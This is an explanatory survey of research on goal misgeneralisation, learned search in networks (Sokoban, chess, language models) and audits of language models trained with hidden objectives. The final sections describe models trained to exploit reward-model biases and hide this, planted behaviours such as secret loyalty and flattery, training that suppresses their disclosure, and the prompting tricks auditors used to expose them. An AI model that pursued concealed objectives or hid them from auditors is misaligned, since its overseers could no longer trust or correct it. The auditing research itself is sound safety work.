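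One proposed remedy is to choose training levels by regret, which is the best possible reward in a level minus the agent's reward there. A procedure called an adversary searches for levels with high regret. It would soon find corridors with the door on the left, where "always go right" has a regret of 1, and would keep supplying them until the policy changed. If a policy's regret is at most ε in every level, its average regret is at most ε for any mixture of those levels, including mixtures that never occurred in training.

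Practical versions only approximate this. In the game with cheese usually in a corner, all of them worked when 1% of levels were unusual, while ordinary training failed. The strongest version could edit levels and used a program that calculated the best possible score in each one. It worked in all three games at every tested share of unusual levels above zero. When the same method had to estimate the best score from the agent's past results, it did worse than ordinary training in the keys-and-chests game. The estimates were unreliable because high scores were hard to reach by chance in levels with few chests.

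The remedy also requires that unusual levels can be generated and that the reward is correct in them. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) instead lets an agent keep learning in the test levels without any reward information there, and reports that this agent generalised correctly to the coin.

### Inside a maze-solving network

An agent that goes to the corner in some mazes and to the cheese in others may not have a single goal. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied one of the networks from the cheese experiment. During its training, the cheese was somewhere in the top-right 5 × 5 squares. They tested it in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner split at a square they call the decision square.

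The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. A simple statistical model that used three distances in the maze was right 82.4% of the time. One was the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, which helped to predict the choice even after Mini and colleagues accounted for the number of steps. An agent that compared route lengths would not need the straight-line distance. The cheese seems to have attracted the network more strongly when it was close in the picture.

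They then looked at the network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output. About halfway through the network, these form 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers. In 11 channels, high values marked the location of the cheese. To test whether the network used this information, they replaced the values in those 11 channels with values from another maze. This changed the most likely move at the decision square in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

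Changing a single activation out of 32,768 was often enough to send the agent towards the corresponding part of the maze, past the real cheese. But this failed for some locations, especially those far from the route to the top-right corner. Moving the cheese was more effective than editing all 11 channels, so other parts of the network must also have tracked the cheese. Some edits worked in only one direction. For example, subtracting the difference that the cheese makes to the activations weakened the network's pursuit of cheese, but adding it had no effect.

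Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that the context determines which one it pursues. We could instead describe a single objective that values both the cheese and the corner, but it would also have to include how close the cheese looks. The edits are stronger evidence than behaviour alone because they show that the network's representation of the cheese's location affects where the agent goes. They don't show that the network searches internally by comparing possible routes.

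### Goals that remain from earlier training

Many current systems go through several stages of training with different objectives. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied how this affects small maze agents. They trained 12 agents to reach one object each, such as a red cross, and then retrained copies on other objects, which gave 108 agents in total. They tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes for each pair.

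The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young used some of the pairs to give each object a score for each agent. For 89.7% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Training had not rewarded a consistent ranking. Shape usually mattered more than colour, whereas colour had mattered more in the experiment with the line and the gem. The feature an agent follows may therefore depend on details of the network and the images.

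Goals from the first stage often survived the second. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of its features' values, and training raises the values of the current goal's features until they add up to a target. In the simplest case, all features start at 0 and are equally easy to learn. If the target is 4, training on a red cross gives red and cross a value of 2 each. A black cross is then already worth 2, so training on it adds only 1 to black and 1 to cross. The final values are 2 for red, 3 for cross and 1 for black. Offered a red ring and a black ring, the agent should choose the red one about 73% of the time, even though its most recent goal was a black cross.

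The full model also allows some features to be easier to learn than others, and lets training on one feature affect the value of another. When fitted only to agents with one stage of training, it also predicted the preferences of agents with two. A version that considered only the last stage did worse, but one that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well as the full model, so the order seems to matter less than which objects the agent trained on. The experiments used one type of network and one training run for each sequence, so we don't know whether the pattern holds for language models.

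### Language models

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses the example of the agent that ignored the moved coin to explain goal misgeneralisation. Some researchers have built examples in language models to study the failure under controlled conditions.

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) first taught a small language model to imitate two characters, Alice and Bob. Every question was labelled A or B. Alice answered correctly when the label was A and refused when it was B, and Bob did the reverse. After this stage, the model responded as each character about half the time.

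They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers, but only on questions with label A. The model began to respond as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% under label A and fell from 40% to zero under label B. The questions were the same under both labels, so the model could still answer them, and training had only changed which of its existing policies it used.

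Their mathematical analysis of an idealised mixture of policies shows that if several policies earn the highest reward in training, one that starts out more common grows faster than the others. A model's final goal may therefore depend on small differences that existed before the reward had any effect.

Retraining another of their models on tasks labelled 2025 improved its performance on those tasks, but not on tasks labelled 2026 or 2027. Further training on the 2026 tasks fixed its performance on those, but still didn't improve it on the 2027 tasks. Developers who keep training a deployed model on recent tasks might therefore keep finding that it fails on new ones. Barzdukas and colleagues built these failures in on purpose and don't expect natural ones to look much like them. Their experiments show that such failures are possible, but don't show that they are common.

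More detailed feedback is one possible remedy for language-model agents. Process reward models, for example, score each step of a model's reasoning instead of only the final answer. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), the evidence for them comes mainly from mathematics, where a checker can judge each step separately. This evidence doesn't show that they can detect an agent that pursues the wrong objective over a long task.

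Sometimes no feedback can separate the right goal from the wrong one. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) give the example of an AI system that answers questions about the weather from instrument readings. Nobody measures sunshine directly, so the developers can't check answers about it against the truth. One possible system reports its own best estimate, while another predicts which answer the evaluators would accept. If the evaluators make no mistakes during training, both systems get perfect scores, but they give different answers when the evaluators would be wrong.

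Friedl and colleagues prove that no training method that relies only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee the honest system. The regret method doesn't avoid this problem, because it needs a correct reward in the cases where the two goals differ. The theorem doesn't establish how often training would produce the dishonest system, and it doesn't rule out methods that examine a system's internals.

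### Is moving right a goal or a habit?

"Goal" may be too strong a word for what the CoinRun agent learned, which may only be a habit of running right and jumping over obstacles. Langosco and colleagues use "goal" for behaviour that looks goal-directed, and they say that their experiments don't demonstrate mesa-optimisation. The test with the permeable wall ruled out the goal of reaching the wall, but its result fits a habit of moving right just as well as it fits a goal of getting as far right as possible.

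The cheese mazes are better evidence of a goal. The route to the corner differs from maze to maze and may lead away from the corner for a while, so an agent with only a fixed tendency to go up and right would often get stuck. Even so, a network might have learned to recognise the right path without its choices depending on the value of what lies at the end.

Psychologists test for this in animals by changing the value of an outcome. A rat first learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then makes the food less attractive, for instance by letting the rat eat until it is full or, as *Navigation through the complex world* (2023) describes, by pairing the food with an unpleasant injection. The rat then gets access to the lever again, but pressing it no longer produces food. If the rat presses less than before, its behaviour depends on the current value of the food. If it presses just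 as much, the behaviour is a habit. The experimenter has to withhold the food during the test because the rat could otherwise learn that pressing now leads to something it doesn't want.

*Predictive representations* (2024) reports that rats tend to press less after moderate training but keep pressing after extensive training, so the same action can change from goal-directed to habitual. For artificial agents, knowing the training algorithm isn't enough to tell which kind an action is. Researchers often equate habits with model-free reinforcement learning, which doesn't use predictions of what each action will lead to. However, *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) notes that more recent accounts dispute this and link habits to repetition.

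The test needs adapting for neural networks. The CoinRun policy has fixed weights, no memory and no input that indicates the coin's value, so lowering that value couldn't affect its behaviour. The policy would appear habitual even if it planned every move. A fair test needs an agent that can learn the value of outcomes from recent experience, such as a network with memory or a language-model agent that can read a record of its earlier actions.

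Suppose such an agent learns that a corridor has apples at the left end and pears at the right, and that pears give more reward, so it goes right every time. In a separate room, it then discovers that pears now reduce its reward. When it returns to the corridor, with no fruit or rewards there, it should go left on its first attempt if it chooses by outcome, and right if it acts from habit. As a control, the experimenter can lower the value of apples for an identical copy, which should keep going right in either case.

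Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, recommend that experiments that try to induce psychiatric states in AI systems include comparisons with identical copies over repeated runs. They also warn that when an experience is described to a language model, it may respond by extrapolating from human writing about similar ones. It would therefore be better to let a language-model agent discover the loss of reward through its own actions than to tell it that pears have become bad.

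For agents without memory, experimenters can use a detour like the one around the crate in the corridor. They would first have to check that the agent can take detours to reach something else, because getting stuck would prove little if it had never learned to take them.

The fruit test isn't conclusive either, because an agent that had often seen fruit lose value in training could have learned a fixed rule for that situation. Experimenters should therefore use outcomes and changes in value that the agent has never encountered.

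## Do trained networks search internally for ways to reach a goal?

The fruit test can show that an agent's choices depend on their outcomes, but not how the network makes those choices. The network might search through possible actions for the one with the best outcome, as a mesa-optimiser does, or it might apply many learned rules. Telling these apart requires looking inside the network. The most detailed evidence comes from a small network that plays a box-pushing puzzle.

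### Why training might produce search

When Hubinger and colleagues introduced mesa-optimisers in 2019, they had no clear examples and argued from theory. Their main argument is that search helps a network to cope with varied situations. They measure optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the number of candidate policies. Suppose that training can supply P bits in total, and that the environment contains N situations which each need a completely different policy. Training can spend f(x) of its bits on building a search procedure that supplies x bits in whatever situation the network meets. It has to spread the rest over all N situations, so each one gets

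(P − f(x))/N + x

The best choice depends on N. If P is 1,000 bits and each bit of search takes 10 bits to build, using all of P to build search gives each situation 100 bits, whatever N is. Training without search divides P among the situations, so each gets 200 bits if there are 5 situations but only 10 if there are 100.

Hubinger and colleagues say that this model makes many questionable assumptions, including that a search procedure is about equally hard to build for any environment. A reader of *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the forum version of their argument, objects that many hard search problems become easy when they have a special structure, so an efficient procedure has to be fitted to its environment. Another reader points out that different tasks often don't need different policies. GPT-2, an early language model, did well on many tasks with the single policy of predicting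 text.

A training method could also favour search if it has an inductive bias towards simple policies, meaning that it tends to find them before complicated ones. A program that finds a way through any maze is much shorter than a list of every turn in a long maze, so the method might arrive at the program even if the network is trained on only one maze.

Search uses a lot of computation each time the network runs, whereas rules learned once, in training, take little computation to apply. In tic-tac-toe, for example, a few rules are enough for perfect play without any search. Most networks also have a fixed number of layers, which limits how many search steps they can carry out before producing an output. A network with a memory can carry out more, because it can store partial results and continue from them at the next step.

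Gradient descent may also be unable to reach a search procedure that would work well, because it proceeds by small improvements and a partly formed search procedure may perform no better than none.

Hubinger and colleagues add that networks trained to predict people may learn to search because people do. A system that can reason about someone else's planning might use the same mechanisms to make its own plans. A forum reader tested this argument by replacing "optimisation" with "photosynthesis". A system that can reason about photosynthesis can't photosynthesise as a result. The argument is more plausible for planning, because planning is a computation, but it remains speculative.

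### Can learned rules do everything that search does?

In the same forum discussion, one commenter argues that a large enough network could reach any level of performance on realistic tasks with learned rules alone. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, combines a neural network with a hand-written search procedure. The commenter expects that the network would still play very well without the search, and that larger networks would play even better.

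Another commenter replies with a game that seems to require search. Two players take turns adding A or B to a string, and a hash function scrambles the string after each turn. Player 1 wins if the first bit of the string is 1 after ten turns. The scrambling leaves no useful pattern to learn, so a player probably can't play well without working through the possible moves. The first commenter accepts the example but doesn't consider it a realistic task.

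Real systems may well combine search with habit. *Some Nuance on Learned Optimisation in the Real World* argues that nothing could choose all its actions by search in an environment as rich as the real world, because the computation would be intractable. People plan some things, such as a trip from London to Edinburgh, and do most others by habit. Their plans serve particular, local objectives rather than a single objective that governs their whole lives. If trained networks are similar, we could find search in a network without finding one lasting mesa-objective.

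### What a demonstration needs

To show that a network chooses actions by search, investigators have to find four things inside it:

- activations that represent more than one possible course of action
- a model of what those actions would lead to
- a criterion that favours some courses over others
- evidence that the favoured course determines what the network does.

A network can represent a plan without having searched for it. For example, a policy that always goes right twice could contain an accurate record of its next two moves without ever having evaluated going left. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) define a plan as a sequence of future actions, and search as a process that generates several partial or complete plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the best.

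Investigators often look for plans by using probes, which are simple models trained to predict some fact from a network's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network might not use it. To test whether it does, investigators change the activations and check whether the network's behaviour changes to match.

Some researchers prefer a purely behavioural definition of planning. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) see little reason to deny that a network plans if it has learned to imitate a planning program almost perfectly. This definition is reasonable for judging competence, but meeting it can't establish that the network has a mesa-objective.

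### Plans in a Sokoban network

In Sokoban, the player walks around a grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make a level impossible to solve. Guez and colleagues trained networks on 10 × 10 levels with four boxes. They used model-free reinforcement learning, so the agent had no simulator of the game to plan with. Their best network has three layers with memory and runs all of them three times before each move. After a billion training steps, it solved 99% of the test levels, compared with 96% for the next-best network. Three networks with built-in planning structures solved between 56% and 84%.

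The network also solved more levels when it had extra time to compute before its first move. A planner should benefit from extra time, but so could a network that applies rules repeatedly.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined the activations of a network of the same design. For each square of the grid, they trained a probe to predict whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. A probe given only the network's activations at that square did far better than one given the picture of the level. Drawn as arrows, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. In one level, the network first represented a direct route that turned out to be blocked, then replaced it with a longer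 one. Bush and colleagues could also steer the agent by changing these representations. The plans emerged in training at the same time as the agent's ability to benefit from extra computation.

Taufeeque and colleagues found in 2024 that a similar probe could predict box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. When they edited the activations to send a box in a new direction, the box went that way in 49% of cases. In many of the failures, the new direction would have trapped the box. The success rate was 82.5% when an attempt counted as successful if any of the three alternative directions worked.

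### Pacing to gain time

The agent sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduced its reward by 0.1. Taufeeque and colleagues concluded that it had learned to do this to gain computing time. Its plans were worse than usual when it began to circle, and they improved about 60% faster per step than at other times. Making the network compute for six steps before its first move removed about 75% of the early circles. Taufeeque and colleagues also trained agents that were penalised less for standing still than for walking, and standing still replaced many of the circles.

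Pacing can be worthwhile even by the stated objective. Solving a level earns 10 and four wasted steps reduce the reward by 0.4, so those steps are worth taking if they raise the chance of solving the level by more than 4 percentage points. (This ignores discounting and the smaller rewards for single boxes.) Six steps of extra computation raised the success rate by 4.7%.

These results also help separate planning errors from preferences, which Armstrong and Mindermann showed can't be done from a policy alone. In levels that the network could solve only with extra time, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early without that time. It might have valued the immediate reward for placing a box more than solving the level, or its planning might have missed that the push would prevent it from solving the level. Extra time prevented the mistake, so bad planning is the better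 explanation, at least in these levels.

### How the network builds its plans

The probes located plans but did not show how the network made them. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traced much of this process through the weights. The network's memory contains 96 channels, each a grid of numbers corresponding to the squares of the level. In 59 of them, called path channels, the numbers represent future moves. A high value at a square in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will be pushed right. Some channels hold moves for the next ten steps or so, while others hold later ones. This lets the network plan to push two boxes across the same square in different directions at different times.

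The network extends its plans with kernels, small tables of weights that update each square from the values of its neighbours. For example, a box might be on square 1 of a row, with its target on square 6. The "box right" channel starts with high values on square 1, where the box is, and square 5, from which one more push would move the box onto the target. A forward kernel then spreads the high value from square 1 to square 2, while a backward kernel spreads the high value from square 5 to square 4. After another step, the two halves of the path meet on square 3. Other kernels continue a path around a corner, but their weights are smaller, so paths tend to go straight until something blocks them.

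Walls produce negative values. If a path runs into a wall, the same kernels carry the negative value back along the path and erase the path, which allows another route to grow from an earlier square. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this backtracking in a level where a path ran into a wall. When they made the values near the wall positive, the network kept the path and planned to push the box straight through the wall.

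If two routes leave the same square in different directions, the channels for those directions suppress each other until only the stronger one stays active. Taufeeque and colleagues call this a winner-takes-all mechanism. When they removed the connections between the "box down" and "box right" channels, two equally good routes both stayed active and the network no longer settled on one.

They then checked that the path channels matter for solving levels. Erasing what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, even though the network could still recompute values from the current picture. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by only 10.5%. The number of channels doesn't explain the difference, because erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still lowered the solve rate by 41.3%.

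They also edited the channels to make the agent take a different action. This worked in 86.3% of cases for the channels that represent box movements, and 53.2% for those that represent the agent's own movements. The second figure is lower partly because the agent's channels affect its actions only when it isn't pushing a box. For the channels that pass on only the next action, it worked in about 99% of cases.

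The network could solve one kind of level on a 20 × 20 grid but not on a 40 × 40 grid, because the values in the path channels faded as the paths got longer. If this explanation is right, stronger kernels should fix the problem. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the relevant weights by a constant, and the network solved the 40 × 40 level without further training. The paper's main text gives the constant as 1.4, but an appendix gives it as 1.2 and shows a plan that got stuck in a loop at 1.4, so 1.2 is probably correct.

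Taufeeque and colleagues still can't explain when the agent switches from one box to another, or why a small change to an obstacle sometimes alters the plan. They found the same kinds of channels and kernels in four more networks with the same design. That design may make such plans especially easy to learn, because it has a memory and its activations are laid out like the level.

### Is the Sokoban network a mesa-optimiser?

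Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues call the network a "concrete example of a mesa-optimizer" in *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, the slides for a talk at the ICLR conference. They say they can identify "sort of a value function" in it, by which they mean the values in the path channels. Targets raise these values, walls lower them, and the winner-takes-all mechanism selects the route with the higher value.

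The network has something corresponding to each of the four requirements. It can represent two routes at once, and its kernels encode where a push moves a box. The values in the path channels determine which route is chosen, and changing them changes what the agent does. The match is weakest for the criterion. The 2024 paper looked for a representation of each plan's value, found none, and concluded with low confidence that the network does not search by evaluating several plans and picking the best. The later work found a mechanism that chooses between routes without computing a score for each complete plan.

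The criterion also differs from the stated reward, as a comparison with the reward's four terms shows.

| Term in the stated reward | What has been located inside the network |
|---|---|
| +10 for solving the level | No separate representation |
| +1 for each box placed on a target | Targets start paths that lead to them, but nothing is known to represent the size of the reward |
| −1 for each box removed from a target | No separate representation |
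| −0.1 for each step | Absent from the values in the path channels |

The network usually takes short routes even though the step penalty is missing from these values. A path grows by about one square each time the network applies a kernel, so a short route normally connects a box to its target before a longer one does, and then suppresses the longer one. To test whether the network chooses the shortest route or the first to connect, Taufeeque and colleagues placed two unfinished routes in its memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7. Each needed two more squares. The network completed both and chose the longer one. When the longer route needed three more squares and the shorter one needed two, it chose the shorter.

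This is a real difference between the stated objective and the criterion inside the network, but it is harmless in ordinary play. Revealing the difference required an artificial memory, because a network that starts from an empty memory usually completes the shorter route first.

The missing −1 matters less than it may seem. Suppose that no box starts on a target, and ignore discounting. The agent then earns 10 + 4 − 0.1T for solving a level in T steps, however often it moves boxes off targets and back on. The rewards for placing and removing boxes are potential shaping, with the number of boxes on targets as the potential, so a planner could ignore them and still do very well. They matter in levels that the agent fails to solve, where it keeps 1 for every box that ends on a target. Such levels would be good for testing whether the network aims to solve the level or to place as many boxes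 as it can.

Whether to call the network a mesa-optimiser depends on how strictly one reads "explicitly represents". It searches, in that it builds alternative routes and selects between them for reasons we can trace. But no separate part of the network holds its objective, so nobody could replace "put boxes on targets" with another goal and leave the search procedure intact. A forum commenter on Hubinger and colleagues' argument similarly expected systems with broad abilities that don't divide neatly into an objective and the capabilities that serve it.

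### Look-ahead in chess networks

Sokoban suits this kind of research because the network is small and its plans are easy to draw. Chess networks are larger, and people built them to win games, not for research. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network from Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that normally pairs the network with a hand-written search procedure. They removed the procedure and examined how the network chooses a move by itself. The network has 109 million weights and keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares of the board.

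The researchers selected 22,500 puzzles that the network could solve and a weaker version could not, so that simple rules would be less likely to explain its success. The best sequence in each puzzle has at least three moves, starting with the player's move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move. If the network looks ahead, the square where the third move lands should affect its choice of first move.

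To test this, Jenner and colleagues made a small change to each position that altered the best move, such as adding or removing a piece. They then ran the network on the original position but replaced its activations on one square with those from the altered position. Replacing the activations on the landing square of the third move, about two-thirds of the way through the network, reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The average reduction was 0.55 for the most influential of the other squares, excluding the altered square and the landing square of the first move.

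They also found a component that often carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. In more than 10% of the puzzles, setting a single number in this component to zero reduced the log odds of the correct move by over 1.5. A probe predicted the best third move from the network's activations with 92% accuracy.

This is strong evidence that the network uses information about later moves when it chooses the first. It doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary games, because the puzzles were selected to make look-ahead likely. The effects were also weaker in puzzles where the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the first move. Following the best line of play is also different from comparing several lines and choosing one. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) addresses this by extending the analysis to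 longer sequences and alternative moves.

Look-ahead doesn't necessarily determine the final move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) applies the same tests to "forgotten" puzzles, where the network favours the right move partway through its computation but ends up preferring another. The paper concludes that learned priors, general tendencies to prefer certain moves, override the look-ahead. If so, a network can contain a working search-like mechanism and still act against its result, and investigators who found only the mechanism would predict the wrong move.

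### Gradient descent inside a network

Some researchers also use "mesa-optimisation" for something quite different. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, can often learn a task from a few examples in their input, without changing their weights. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022) and *Uncovering Mesa-Optimization Algorithms in Transformers* (2023), Johannes von Oswald and colleagues proposed that transformers do this by running gradient descent internally.

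Suppose that the input contains pairs of numbers xᵢ and yᵢ, and that the network has to predict the y that goes with a new x. One method is to fit a line y = wx by gradient descent on the squared error:

L(w) = ½ · Σ (w · xᵢ − yᵢ)²

Starting from w = 0, a step of size η gives w = η · Σ yᵢxᵢ, so the prediction for the new x is

η · Σ yᵢ · (xᵢ · x)

A transformer can compute the same formula with attention, which adds up stored values from different positions in the input, each weighted by how well its position matches the current one. If the stored values are the yᵢ and the match is the product of xᵢ and x, a simplified form of attention produces exactly this prediction.

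For example, with the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), a new x of 3 and a step size of 0.1, one step gives w = 0.1 · (2 · 1 + 4 · 2) = 1 and a prediction of 3. The next layer can repeat the process on the remaining errors, which gives w = 1.5 and a prediction of 4.5. Further layers bring the prediction closer to the correct answer, 6.

Von Oswald and colleagues trained small transformers on problems of this kind and found that the learned weights closely matched the construction. In the second paper, they found a similar process in transformers trained to predict the next item in sequences generated by simple rules.

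It is less clear that pretrained language models work this way. In *Do Pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023), Lingfeng Shen, Aayush Mishra and Daniel Khashabi object that the theory relies on simplified networks and on training designed for the task. They also point out that a gradient step adds up the contributions of all the examples, so their order makes no difference, whereas order often affects a language model's answers. They found that in-context learning and actual gradient descent on the same examples changed a language model's outputs in different ways.

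Even where the theory is correct, the network's internal objective is only to reduce a temporary model's prediction error on the examples in the input. The network does this by adjusting w, not by choosing between actions or plans, and the objective doesn't rank outcomes in the world. Taufeeque and colleagues likewise say that fitting a regression in this way isn't agentic behaviour.

### Planning in language models

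Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and they are trained to predict each token from the ones before it. They might still need to prepare for later tokens. Rhyming verse is a good test of whether they do, because a writer who doesn't think of the rhyme until the last word of a line may find no word that both rhymes and makes sense.

Jack Lindsey, Wes Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The model ended the second line with "rabbit". Before it wrote any of that line, its activations contained patterns associated with "rabbit" and "habit". When the researchers suppressed the pattern for "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit". When they added a pattern for "green", it ended the line with "green". The rest of the line also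 changed to lead up to the new word.

So the model represented more than one possible ending, and its choice of ending influenced the words before it. The experiment provides less evidence about the other two requirements. The researchers didn't find a process that predicted how each line would turn out and compared the results. The model may simply have associated "grab it" with several rhymes and followed the strongest association. Taufeeque and colleagues also note that explanations of this kind apply only to the prompt studied, while their own analysis of the Sokoban network's weights applies to any input.

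In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen looked for similar behaviour in a family of open models with between 0.6 billion and 14 billion weights. They used sentences in which a later word affects an earlier one, as when "accountant" requires "an" before it instead of "a". The larger models were more likely to have an internal representation of the later word that influenced their choice of the earlier one. On rhyming couplets, the models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the larger ones seldom planned far ahead.

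These plans are short compared with the 50 steps in Sokoban, possibly because a language model can plan more easily by writing its plan down.

### Search in written reasoning

Many current language models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The text acts as a memory, so the model can do much longer calculations than its layers could in one pass. If Hubinger and colleagues are right about memory, this should make search easier to learn.

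In the number game Countdown, for instance, a model might have to reach 24 from the numbers 3, 5 and 9. It can write that 9 + 5 + 3 makes only 17, go back, and find that 3 · 5 + 9 works. All the parts of a search are then visible: the options, their results, the target and the decision to try something else.

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues (2025) trained two small language models on Countdown to study how reinforcement learning affects search. One improved much more than the other, and before training it had already been more likely to check its work and backtrack. When the researchers first gave the weaker model examples of reasoning with these habits, reinforcement learning improved it about as much as the other model, even if the examples reached wrong answers. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have strengthened a search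 procedure that the models could already carry out, at least in part. Bush and colleagues point to a similar case in DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained mainly by reinforcement learning, which began to correct itself partway through its reasoning.

A search written out in a model's reasoning still has to meet the requirement that it causally affect the answer. A model could settle on an answer internally and then write reasoning that leads to it. Tamera Lanham and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested for this by cutting a model's reasoning short or inserting mistakes into it. The final answer changed often on some tasks and hardly ever on others. An investigator who finds a search in a model's reasoning therefore has to check whether that particular answer depended on it.

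The criterion in these examples also comes from the prompt. If the target changes from 24 to 30, the same model searches for a way to reach 30. This kind of search makes a model better at pursuing whatever goal it currently has, but a goal that lasts for only one task is little evidence of what the model would pursue across different tasks.

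## Can investigators find an objective that was deliberately trained in?

Taufeeque and colleagues traced the Sokoban network's plans through its weights, but a modern language model is too large for anyone to do this. Researchers have to use less direct methods to work out what it pursues, and they usually have no right answer to check their conclusions against. One solution is to train a known objective into a model and have investigators who don't know the objective look for it. The share of these planted objectives that a method finds measures how well the method works.

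### A model that tries to please reward models

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the two stages of this training. The first used invented documents about a fictional Oxford study that listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models. Some were harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, while others were harmful, such as an aversion to telling users to see a doctor. The second stage taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal this.

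Marks and colleagues could use the other five biases to test what the model had learned. If it had learned only 47 separate habits, it should not act on biases it knew about only from the documents. They found that it did act on biases that training had not reinforced. "Do what reward models like" is therefore a better as-if objective for this model than a list of habits, because it correctly predicts behaviour that nobody trained. The test doesn't show that the model searches for the answer with the highest expected score. It may have learned a simpler rule, such as doing anything it associates with reward models.

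### The blind contest

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how Marks and colleagues had trained it. Three teams could examine the model's internals and search its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only prompt the model and read its answers, and did not find the objective.

The successful teams used several methods, including behavioural probing, which means trying many prompts and looking for oddities, such as chocolate in an unlikely recipe. Marks and colleagues also introduced a way around the model's training to conceal its objective. That training applied to what the model writes as the assistant, so an investigator can ask it to write the user's next message instead, which may reveal information the assistant would hide.

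A team that has noticed an oddity can search the training data for related documents. In this case, the data contained documents that explicitly described the biases.

Sparse autoencoders offer another way in. A sparse autoencoder approximates a model's activations h as a sum of a few features from a large learned set:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed direction, and almost all the strengths a are zero for any given input. To interpret a feature, investigators look at the texts for which its strength is highest. For this model, those texts could include the invented documents, so the autoencoder also let investigators search the training data. Later experiments with automated auditors support this interpretation. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, auditors could succeed with an autoencoder trained on the model's own training data, but failed with one trained without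 the invented documents.

### Automating the audit

Human investigators can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. An automated auditor can start afresh as often as researchers like, so they can measure how much each tool helps. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) presents three such auditors, all built from language models.

The first agent investigated Marks and colleagues' model and found its objective in 13% of runs. It often fixated on an early hypothesis. Running many copies in parallel and having another agent combine their findings raised the success rate to 42%. The second agent writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher has specified, and in 88% of runs its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The third holds hundreds of conversations to look for anything worrying. It found 7 of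 10 planted behaviours, but a person had to review the transcripts.

The gap between 88% and 13% suggests that testing for a known behaviour is much easier than discovering an unknown objective, although the tasks also differed in other ways. The 13% and 42% may overestimate performance on a new case, because Anthropic developed and scored the first agent on the same game.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

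A single game can't show whether a method works in general. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, with 14 behaviours trained in across them, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. Many of these behaviours are closer to habits than to objectives, so a high score on this benchmark doesn't necessarily mean that an auditor can work out why a model behaves as it does.

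Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on example conversations in which the assistant showed the behaviour, and others on 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which an AI system had shown it. When they released the models, they reported that after this stage of training, the document-trained models revealed their behaviour in response to about 51% of test prompts, and the conversation-trained models in response to about 9%.

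They then trained the models to stop revealing the behaviour, again in two ways. The weaker method used examples of answers that did not reveal it. The stronger method, KTO, also penalised answers that did, and lowered the rates to about 2% and 1%.

An automated auditor investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always hold ordinary conversations with the model, and most of the extra tools changed how it prompted the model. With prefilling, it chose the first words of the model's answer. With text completion, the model continued text outside the chat format. The auditor used these tools much better when a helper model wrote many varied prompts for it.

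| Tools available to the auditor | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three tools without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
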